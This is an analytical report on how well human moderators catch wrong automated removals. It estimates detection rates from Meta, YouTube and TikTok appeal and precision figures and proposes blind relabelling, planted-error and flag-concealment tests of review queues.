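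Outside reviewers may also read a rule differently from the platform. The Centre asks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, but it interprets those policies in light of human rights. In a French dispute, Meta had left up a post claiming that people who don't identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. The Centre recommended removing it, relying on the stated purpose of Meta's hateful conduct rule and on general principles such as dignity and safety. Reviewers can apply the same broad reading to a removal. A moderator told to follow detailed instructions literally could reach the opposite answer without misapplying them. Such differences in interpretation are less likely to explain Meta's own reversals of shortlisted cases, because there the company is applying its own rules.

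The Centre's reviewers could also consider a post far more carefully than a moderator who has seconds. The Centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision in its second reporting period, though it may have spent much of that time waiting for the platform. The reviewers' disagreement can show that a removal was wrong, but not that the moderator who upheld it had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

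Wrongly upheld removals can still be numerous even though users choose whether to persist. In the example with 100,000 upheld removals, the outside body's 51% is ten times the true error rate, but 4,500 of the 5,000 people whose posts were wrongly removed never contact it.

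## Estimating independent judgment from published figures

Outside bodies examine too few upheld removals to measure how often moderators miss a mistake. Platforms publish results for millions of appeals, but very different reviewers can produce the same reversal rate, whether high or low. A short equation shows what else an outsider would need to know.

### One published rate and three unknowns

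An appeal can succeed because the removal was wrong and the reviewer recognised it. It can also succeed because the reviewer reversed a removal that was correct. The reversal rate counts both:

R = w·d + (1 − w)·f

R is the share of appeals that succeed, and w is the share of appealed removals that were wrong. The detection rate, d, is the probability that a reviewer reverses a wrong removal, and f is the probability that a reviewer reverses a correct one. For example, if 300 of 1,000 appealed removals were wrong, and reviewers reverse 70% of those and 5% of the other 700, then 210 + 35 = 245 appeals succeed, so R is 24.5%.

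Platforms publish R but not w, d or f. YouTube's R was 9.6% in the second half of 2025, according to figures Maynard compiled. The table shows the detection rate that would produce 9.6% under different assumptions.

| Share of appealed removals that were wrong (w) | d if f = 0 | d if f = 2% | d if f = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 96% | 78% | 51% |
| 25% | 38% | 32% | 23% |
| 50% | 19% | 17% | 14% |

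In the top left cell, YouTube's reviewers catch nearly every mistake and most users who appeal have no case. In the bottom left cell, half the users have a good case, and reviewers reject four out of five of those appeals. The 9.6% figure fits both cells equally well. Even a small f matters when most removals are correct, because it then applies to many appeals.

The gap between d and f shows independent judgment, which the detection rate alone can't establish. A reviewer who grants every appeal has a detection rate of 100%. One who grants 9.6% of appeals at random has a detection rate of 9.6% and reverses correct removals just as often.

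A fairly weak assumption gives a lower limit on d. If reviewers reverse wrong removals at least as often as correct ones, d can't be lower than R, because R is a weighted average of d and f. YouTube's detection rate would then be at least 9.6%, a limit too low to be very informative. The assumption is reasonable for appeals as a whole but could fail for some kinds of post. For example, a reviewer might restore a threat in coded language but uphold the removal of a poem that quotes a slur.

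### How Meta measures precision

An outsider needs some idea of w to narrow the range. Precision, the share of removed posts that really broke the rules, is a starting point, and Meta now publishes it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global figures, which were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. By Meta's estimate, then, about 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were wrong.

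Meta also said in 2025 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Like Facebook's 100% accuracy figure, this mostly reflects the posts Meta leaves up, so it can't be used to judge appeals.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the method. People label each post in a sample of those Meta acted on as violating or not, and the share labeled violating is the precision estimate. The estimate covers decisions by software and by reviewers together, so it can't show which of them made the mistakes. In its worked example, Meta writes that at a precision of 98% to 99%, 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items were "incorrectly identified as violating", where it must mean "correctly".

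Unlike appeal statistics, this estimate doesn't depend on who appeals, but it has a margin of error. Meta says it expresses this as a 95% range, but its summary for the first half of 2026 gives only the rounded averages. If Meta had labelled 1,000 Instagram posts and found that 92% broke its rules, the range would be about 90.3% to 93.7%. The share of wrong removals could then be anything from 6.3% to 9.7%, a wide range for a number that the rest of the calculation depends on. Meta has probably labelled more posts than that, but its description of the method doesn't give the sample size.

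Larger samples can't correct mistakes by the labellers. Meta acknowledges that these happen and says it may have two people label a post and a third settle any disagreement. Like Meta's audits, this catches careless mistakes but not those that most reviewers would make.

Two invented cases show how far labelling errors could move measured precision from its true value. In the first, Meta's true precision is 88%. Labellers mark 2% of the violations as harmless and mistake 40% of the wrong removals for violations, so the measured precision is 91%. In the second, true precision is 95%. Labellers mark 4% of the violations as harmless and mistake 10% of the wrong removals for violations, so the measured precision is 92%. Marking violations as harmless has a large effect even at a low error rate because most removals are correct.

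There is some evidence that Meta's labels change with its procedures. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's estimates of the prevalence of several kinds of violating content rose. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which had changed how people labelled the samples. Meta also estimates precision from labelled samples, so a change in training could plausibly affect those estimates too.

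The labellers may also change. In March 2026, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that AI tools would help measure prevalence, starting with the next reports. Meta didn't say whether it would also use them to measure precision. If it did, and a language model labelled posts that a similar model had removed, wrong removals would be counted as correct whenever both models made the same mistake.

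Meta's precision measurement also covers most, but not all, of its enforcement actions under its Community Standards. Meta says it is still working to cover the rest and to add languages. An outsider can't tell whether the decisions left out are more or less accurate than those measured.

### From precision to the share of justified appeals

If users appealed wrong and correct removals equally often, the share of appealed removals that were wrong (w) would equal the share of all removals that were wrong, which is 8% on Instagram. No more than 8% of appeals could then succeed unless reviewers also reversed correct removals. Instagram's reversal rate is far higher, so either reviewers reverse a substantial share of correct removals (f) or users appeal wrong removals much more often than correct ones.

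How much more often users appeal wrong removals than correct ones depends on R, the share of appeals that succeed. Maynard gives an R of 39.9% for the service that is probably Instagram. Of 10,000 removals at 92% precision, 9,200 are correct and 800 are wrong. If users appeal 1% of the correct removals, that makes 92 appeals of correct removals. If reviewers never reverse a correct removal, every successful appeal must come from the 800 wrong ones. For 39.9% of appeals to succeed, users must then appeal at least 61 of the 800, or 7.6%. So they appeal wrong removals at least 7.6 times as often as correct ones. The ratio must be higher if reviewers uphold any of the wrong removals that users appeal.

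In general, the lowest possible ratio is R/(1 − R) multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is precision.

The 39.9% figure comes from a secondary source and includes accounts as well as posts. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) lists posts separately. Meta restored 559,393 posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, which is 37.4% of complaints. With that rate, the ratio falls from 7.6 to 6.9.

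This estimate still combines EU complaints with a global precision figure from a year later. The result varies widely depending on the precision figure chosen.

| Precision of Instagram's removals | What the figure covers | Lowest ratio at a 37.4% reversal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 87% (Meta says "more than") | Worldwide, third quarter of 2025 | 4.0 |
| 92% | Worldwide, first half of 2026 | 6.9 |
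| 97% | EU, second half of 2025, automated moderation | 19 |

The 97% is Meta's own figure for its DSA report, as collected by Trujillo and colleagues. It is hard to reconcile with the number of posts Meta restored after complaints. Instagram removed 14.3 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. If 3% of those removals were wrong, that would be about 429,000 posts, but Meta restored about 559,000 after complaints. Both figures could still be right if removals by people were much less accurate than removals by software, if precision improved in the second half of the year, or if Meta restored many posts that broke the rules.

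TikTok's figures are inconsistent in the same way. Trujillo and colleagues list a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation and 258.7 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative in the EU in the second half of 2025. If 2.4% of those actions were wrong, there were 6.2 million mistakes. But TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same six months. Some of those complaints may have concerned older decisions, or posts that TikTok had left up after a report. Whatever the reason, combining TikTok's precision and reversal rate in one equation would give a meaningless result.

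The share of removed posts that a platform restores can be used to check any precision figure. If every restoration corrected a mistake, at least that share of removals was wrong. Across all rules, Instagram restored 3.9% of the posts it removed in the EU, so precision there was at most about 96%. For nudity, it restored 12.7%, so precision was at most 87%, below the global average of 92%. For hateful conduct, it restored only 2.4%, which could mean that the removals were more accurate, that fewer users appealed or that reviewers missed more mistakes. We therefore can't assume that the 92% average applies to hateful conduct.

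Instagram's automation overturn rate also varied by language, from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish, so the worldwide 8% share of wrong removals is probably a poor estimate for Danish.

Precision also changes over time. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Meta used language models to find more nudity on Facebook, and it credits this for a drop in how common nudity was. Reviewers handling appeals in 2026 therefore see mistakes made partly by different software than in 2025.

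Even a perfectly matched precision figure would not determine the detection rate, because the appeal ratio is unknown. YouTube reports a precision of 86.35% for its automated moderation of users' content. If users appealed wrong and correct removals equally often, w would be 13.7% and, with f = 0, the 9.6% reversal rate would imply a detection rate of 70%. If they appealed wrong removals five times as often, w would be 44% and the detection rate 22%. YouTube's precision figure may also be unreliable, since it comes from the same set of indicators as its implausible recall of 0.15%.

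### Repeated mistakes without deference

Reviewers on appeal can judge every post for themselves and still catch only, say, 18% of wrong removals. So even if an outsider learned that rate, it wouldn't be enough to show that the reviewers mostly trust whoever or whatever removed the post.

Suppose 10% of a group of wrongly flagged posts are misleading, perhaps because the decisive image is hidden or the instructions lead to the wrong answer. Reviewers misjudge these posts 90% of the time and the other posts 1% of the time. They ignore the flag and don't see each other's decisions.

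| | Misleading posts (10% of the total) | Other posts (90%) | All posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer is wrong | 90% | 1% | 9.9% |
| Two reviewers are both wrong | 81% | 0.01% | 8.1% |

If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about 1% of the time (9.9% of 9.9%). In the table, both are wrong eight times as often, because the same posts mislead them.

d therefore means different things at different stages. When software removes posts by itself, the reviewer on appeal is the first person to see them and catches 90% of the mistakes. When a person has already reviewed the flags and caught the easy mistakes, an equally good reviewer on appeal catches only 18% of those that remain. Adding human review before removal could therefore sharply lower a platform's detection rate on appeal, even though more of its users' posts would stay up.

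A published reversal rate combines appeals against removals made by software alone with appeals against removals that a person had already confirmed. Software made 86% of Instagram's post removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, so for many users the appeal was probably the first human review. If half of the wrong removals on appeal came from software alone and half from flags that a person had confirmed, the reviewers in this example would detect 54% of them overall, a figure that describes neither kind of appeal well.

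Deference can produce the same table. Suppose no posts are misleading, but the review tool displays a high confidence score for 10% of the wrong flags. Each reviewer follows a high score 90% of the time and makes mistakes on 1% of the other posts. One reviewer is again wrong 9.9% of the time, and two are both wrong 8.1% of the time. Nobody could use the number of mistakes to tell which explanation is correct, however many decisions the platform published.

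Reviewers can defer to the software and still make mistakes that look independent. If tired reviewers approve one flag in ten at random without reading the post, and judge the rest perfectly, two of them will both approve a wrong flag only 1% of the time. So whether errors repeat doesn't show whether reviewers are deferring. They might also defer on harder posts despite the 98% success rate for one image, the Colombian police cartoon.

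What a platform should do depends on why reviewers confirm wrong removals. If the posts themselves are misleading, reviewers need better instructions or a view of the whole post, and hiding the flag would not help. If reviewers are following a displayed score, removing it might help immediately.

### What can be bounded for Instagram

Instagram posts in the EU in the first half of 2025 are one of the better cases for an estimate, because Meta reports removals, complaints and restorations for the same period and place. Restorations that follow complaints made before 2025 probably have only a modest effect on totals this large.

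If Meta's appeals process reversed wrong removals at least as often as correct ones, the reversal rate is the minimum share of appealed wrong removals that it detected. Without any precision figure, that share could be anywhere from 37.4% to 100%. For hateful conduct, the minimum is only 16%. Software may have decided some of these appeals, so the range applies to Meta's appeals process, not necessarily to its human reviewers.

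Precision can also be used to estimate the share of all wrong removals that were corrected. About 1.14 million of the 14.3 million removals were wrong at 92% precision, or about 1.86 million at 87%. Even if every one of the 559,393 restorations corrected a mistake, they would cover 49% of the wrong removals in the first case and 30% in the second. At least half of the wrongly removed posts, and perhaps 70%, were therefore not restored through an appeal, because either the user never appealed or Meta rejected the appeal.

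An outsider can't separate those two groups. The table shows how the detection rate varies with the share of wrong removals that users appealed, still assuming that Meta restored only posts that the rules allow.

| Share of wrong removals that users appealed | Detection rate at 92% precision | Detection rate at 87% precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Impossible | 75% |
| 50% | 98% | 60% |
| 75% | 65% | 40% |

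At 92% precision, the detection rate must be at least 49%, because a lower rate would require more wrong removals than existed to produce so many successful appeals. This is higher than the 37.4% floor, but it relies on a precision figure from another year and assumes that no posts were restored undeservedly. If a fifth of the restored posts had broken the rules, the 49% floor would drop to 39%. At 87% precision, the floor stays at 37.4%.

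So the plausible range for Instagram is from somewhat over a third to nearly all. That range fits both careful reviewers, if users often don't bother to appeal, and careless reviewers who reject most of the valid appeals they see.

EU law doesn't currently require platforms to report the figure that would settle this, the accuracy of human moderators' decisions. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* mentions moderators' qualifications and language skills among the things the largest platforms must report, but not accuracy.

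The most useful missing number is the share of rejected appeals in which the removal was wrong. A platform could estimate it by relabelling a random sample of the removals it upheld on appeal. Of every 1,000 appeals over Instagram posts, about 374 succeeded and 626 failed. Each additional wrong removal among the 626 lowers the detection rate by an amount that can be calculated.

| Share of rejected appeals in which the removal was wrong | Detection rate if every restoration was deserved | Detection rate if a fifth were not |
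| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 92% | 91% |
| 10% | 86% | 83% |
| 30% | 67% | 61% |
| 50% | 54% | 49% |

The error rate among rejected appeals would help more than w, the share of appealed removals that were wrong, because the detection rate calculated from it barely depends on how many restorations were undeserved. Suppose Meta published only w, and it was 43.7%, the value the 10% row implies if every restoration was deserved. The detection rate would be 86% if every restoration was deserved but 68% if a fifth were not, a gap of 18 points. If Meta published the error rate among rejected appeals instead, the gap would be three points.

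Meta may already have most of the data needed to estimate how many of the removals it upholds on appeal are wrong. About one in ten Instagram removals in the EU led to a complaint, so a sample of 10,000 removed posts labelled to measure precision would include roughly 650 whose removal Meta had upheld on appeal. If 10% of those removals were wrong, the margin of error would be a little over two percentage points. Meta would need specialists to label these posts, with the whole post in view, because ordinary reviewers following the same instructions would miss many of the same mistakes.

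## Testing a review queue directly

Relabelling rejected appeals would show how many wrong removals a platform leaves in place, but not why its reviewers missed them. Finding out why requires testing the queue itself. Blind relabelling measures how many mistakes get through. Planting known errors in the queue measures how often reviewers confirm them, and hiding the machine flag at random measures how much the flag contributes to those confirmations.

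### Blind relabelling

The tester draws a random sample of posts that software flagged and a reviewer then removed. Two specialists judge each post separately, and a third settles disagreements. All three see the whole post, including the caption and every image, but not the software's score, the reviewer's decision or the result of any appeal.

If the sample contained only removed posts, specialists who knew this would know the earlier decision on each post. Meta's precision measurement may have this problem, because Meta samples only posts it has acted on and doesn't mention hiding anything from the labellers. Including flagged posts that reviewers left up avoids this problem.

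To calculate how often reviewers confirm a wrong flag, the tester also needs the flagged posts that reviewers left up. Suppose reviewers remove 80,000 of 100,000 flagged posts and leave up 20,000. Specialists relabel 1,000 from each group and find that the rules allow 5% of the removed posts and 90% of the posts left up. That makes 4,000 wrong removals and 18,000 wrong flags that reviewers caught, so they confirmed 4,000 of 22,000 wrong flags, or 18%. The 5% is the share of removals that were wrong, which depends mostly on how often the software was right. With samples of this size, the true confirmation rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 22%.

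To catch flawed instructions, the tester can ask the specialists whether the public rules allow the post and whether the reviewers' instructions required its removal. If both are true, the instructions are at fault. When a reviewer with good instructions confirms a wrong removal, relabelling still can't show whether they trusted the flag or misread the post.

Specialists also can't easily agree on the right label for some posts. The Oversight Board asked Meta to assess each year how accurately it handles veiled threats, including how often it wrongly removes political speech. Meta called this "challenging" because the right answer can depend on regional or historical context. At the end of 2025, it was still considering whether its escalation teams could evaluate samples of escalated posts. Those samples would leave out every post that an at-scale reviewer removed without escalating, and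 those posts would include many of the confirmation errors.

### Planted errors

Specialists collect posts that the rules allow. The tester puts copies into the normal queue, marked as machine-flagged, and reviewers judge them along with the other posts. The system records the decisions on these copies but doesn't carry them out, so no user loses a post. The result is the share of planted posts that reviewers confirm as violations.

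The required number of posts is 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m², where p is the expected confirmation rate and m is the acceptable margin of error. A rate of 30% and a margin of five percentage points require 323 posts. At 30 seconds per post, reviewing them would take less than three hours in total.

The tester should also plant known violations. Otherwise, a reviewer who allowed everything would get a perfect score.

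The formula assumes independent decisions, but some reviewers are more inclined to agree with a flag than others. If ten people decide about 32 planted posts each, and decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the margin grows from five points to about eight. Spreading the posts across many reviewers reduces this effect. It also helps to use 323 different posts rather than 20, as Meta did in its experiment at five sites.

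To test appeals as well, the tester can send each post whose removal the first reviewer confirmed to a second reviewer. If the first reviewers confirm 97 of 323 removals, the margin of error for the second stage could be as much as ten percentage points because the sample is so small. The second reviewer must be a different person from the first. The Board has asked Meta to stop reviewers from deciding appeals against their own decisions. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated in June 2026, shows that the company was still assessing whether this was feasible.

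The biggest weakness of planted errors is that the result depends largely on which posts are chosen. Reviewers would hardly ever confirm a flag on a holiday photo, but they might confirm most flags on posts like the Argentine poem. Posts that Meta restored on appeal are probably too easy, since a reviewer has already recognised the mistake, and those it restored only after the Board selected them are probably too hard.

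A more representative method than planting posts is to have specialists label a random sample of new flags while reviewers handle the same flags as usual. However, if 10% of flags are wrong, specialists have to label about 3,230 posts to find 323 wrong ones.

Reviewers may also notice the test and become more careful. But if 100 reviewers each decide 840 posts a day, 323 planted posts would be only about one in 260 of a single day's decisions, so they would be hard to spot. Meta already tests some reviewers openly. In 2025, it gave at-scale reviewers extra training on accusations of blasphemy, with regional examples and a final assessment. Such an assessment can show whether reviewers understand a rule, but not whether they apply it when they have hundreds of other posts to review and don't know that anyone is checking.

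### Random concealment

A reviewer may confirm a planted error because they defer to the software or because the post is hard to judge, and the tester can't tell which from planted errors alone. To separate the two, the tester uses the same kind of posts but decides at random whether the reviewer sees that software flagged or removed the post. Everything else, including the instructions and the time available, stays the same.

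In this invented example, reviewers confirm 30% of wrong flags in all three queues when they can see the flag.

| Why reviewers make mistakes | Confirmed when the flag is visible | Confirmed when the flag is hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only because the posts are difficult | 30% | 30% |
| Mostly because the posts are difficult, partly because of the flag | 30% | 20% |
| Mostly because of the flag | 30% | 5% |

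Hiding the flag would help a lot in the last queue and not at all in the first.

A test needs about 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² posts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between confirmation rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 30% from 20% takes about 290 posts in each group, and distinguishing 25% from 20% takes about 1,090. A test with 290 posts in each group wouldn't measure the difference precisely, though. If it found exactly 30% and 20%, the effect of the flag could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points.

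Hiding the score would also distinguish the previous section's two sets of reviewers, those misled by the posts and those misled by seeing the score. The error rate would fall from 9.9% to 1% for reviewers misled by the score and stay the same for the others. About 100 posts in each group would be enough to detect a fall that large.

Each reviewer should see some posts with the flag and some without. An unusually strict reviewer then affects both groups, so differences between reviewers distort the result less.

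Reviewers can often guess what the tester has hidden. If software flagged every post in a queue, hiding the label on one of them conceals very little. The test then measures the effect of displaying the label, but not the effect of reviewers' general expectation that flagged posts break the rules. In such a queue, a small difference between decisions made with and without the label is therefore weak evidence that reviewers judge independently. Adding posts that users reported, and others picked at random, would make guessing harder.

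Hiding the flag can also remove useful information, such as which rule the software flagged the post under. The test must therefore also include known violations, to check whether reviewers miss more of them without the flag. If hiding the flag prevented ten wrong removals but let through fifty real threats, a platform might reasonably keep showing it.

Meta described three experiments to the Board in 2022, none of which varied whether reviewers could see a machine flag. The Board also requested a study of second reviews, which Meta still listed as in progress in June 2026, although it categorised the study as work the company already does.

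### Why each language and type of speech needs its own sample

Reviewers can have a low overall error rate and still usually get one group of posts wrong. Suppose they confirm 10% of wrong flags in English and 70% in an Arabic dialect. If 95% of the sample is in English, the overall rate is only 13%. A sample of 323 posts might contain only 16 in the dialect, too few to measure its rate reliably.

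Different types of speech need separate samples because reviewers misjudge them for different reasons. They may remove a news report because the definition of praise is too broad, and a reclaimed slur because they can't see the rest of the post. Hiding the flag from reviewers could affect their decisions on one type and not the other, and a combined average wouldn't show which problem to fix.

Testing counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, satire and news reports in all 24 official EU languages takes 96 samples, or about 31,000 posts at 323 each. Reviewers could decide them in about 260 hours, but finding and labelling them, at 15 minutes of specialists' time per post, would occupy between four and five people for a year. If the platform accepts a margin of ten points, it needs only 81 posts per sample, or about 7,800 in total, and can then run larger tests where the results look bad.

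In the smallest languages, the number of reviewers limits a test more than the number of posts does. Meta has only one Maltese-speaking moderator, so a test in Maltese would measure that person's accuracy, with no other moderator's to compare it with.

### What became of Meta's counter-speech assessment

After the wampum belt case, the Board asked Meta to test how accurately it applied the exceptions to its hate speech rules. Meta cited three obstacles: it had no labelled sample, it had no record of why posts were allowed, and the test would take up review time. It added that its rules had no separate categories for artistic expression or human rights, so it could test only the exceptions in general.

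If specialists labelled a sample of 323 posts beforehand, reviewers wouldn't have to record anything extra. At 15 minutes per post, the labelling would take about 81 hours, not counting the time the specialists would need to find suitable posts.

By February 2023, Meta was testing a menu that let users give a reason for their appeal, including "It's satire" and "It's to raise awareness, educate or protest". Specialists could search appeals with these reasons for posts that fall under an exception. If one in ten qualified, they would have to read about 3,230 posts to find 323.

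Anyone testing a review queue with wrongly removed posts would have to choose the posts carefully. Those that a reviewer removed would make the confirmation rate look too high, because a person has already misjudged them. Posts that software removed without human review don't have this problem, but they may differ from the less certain cases that software normally sends to people.

Meta (2023) reported that for some types of violation, it already required at least three trained reviewers to agree on a post's label before the post entered a matching bank. Meta could use the same procedure to build a collection of allowed posts.

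Meta instead ran the experiment at five sites, without testing the exceptions, and declared the recommendation complete in August 2022. The June 2026 table still lists it as partly implemented and complete, which means Meta plans no further updates.

The Board also asked for a similar assessment of news reporting about banned groups. In November 2022, Meta (2022) expected to explore a tag for posts that reviewers allowed as news. By May 2023, it was training reviewers on a revised definition of praise and exploring classifiers to track how they applied the exception, but its update no longer mentioned the tag. Meta's table now lists this recommendation, too, as partly implemented and complete, and gives no accuracy figure.

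### Who could run the tests

A platform can run all three tests more easily than anyone else, because it controls the queue and employs or contracts the reviewers. But it can also choose easy posts or publish only favourable results. The Oversight Board asked Meta early on to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals. According to the Board's tracker, Meta reported doing this or described it as existing work, but published nothing to demonstrate it.

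The Board later asked Meta to publish its internal audits of human and automated decisions on hate speech, in a form that allowed comparison between languages or regions. That request was still in progress at the end of 2025. Meta had launched the first version of a new system for measuring precision and "reviewer effectiveness", and promised to share data with the Board as it matured. The data would have to separate posts that software flagged from posts that users reported to be useful for judging how often reviewers confirm wrong automated removals.

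In the EU, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to relevant data. The audits cover the duty to have qualified staff supervise complaint handling. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy for those staff, so an auditor could find a platform compliant without checking how many wrong removals the staff uphold.

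Blind relabelling is the easiest test for an auditor, because it uses decisions that reviewers have already made. The auditor should draw the sample, so that the platform can't leave out awkward posts, and needs specialists independent of the platform to decide the right answers. Planted-error and concealment tests require changes to the platform's software, so someone at the company has to know about them. A regulator that ordered these tests could choose the posts and dates and require the platform to keep them secret from reviewers and their managers.
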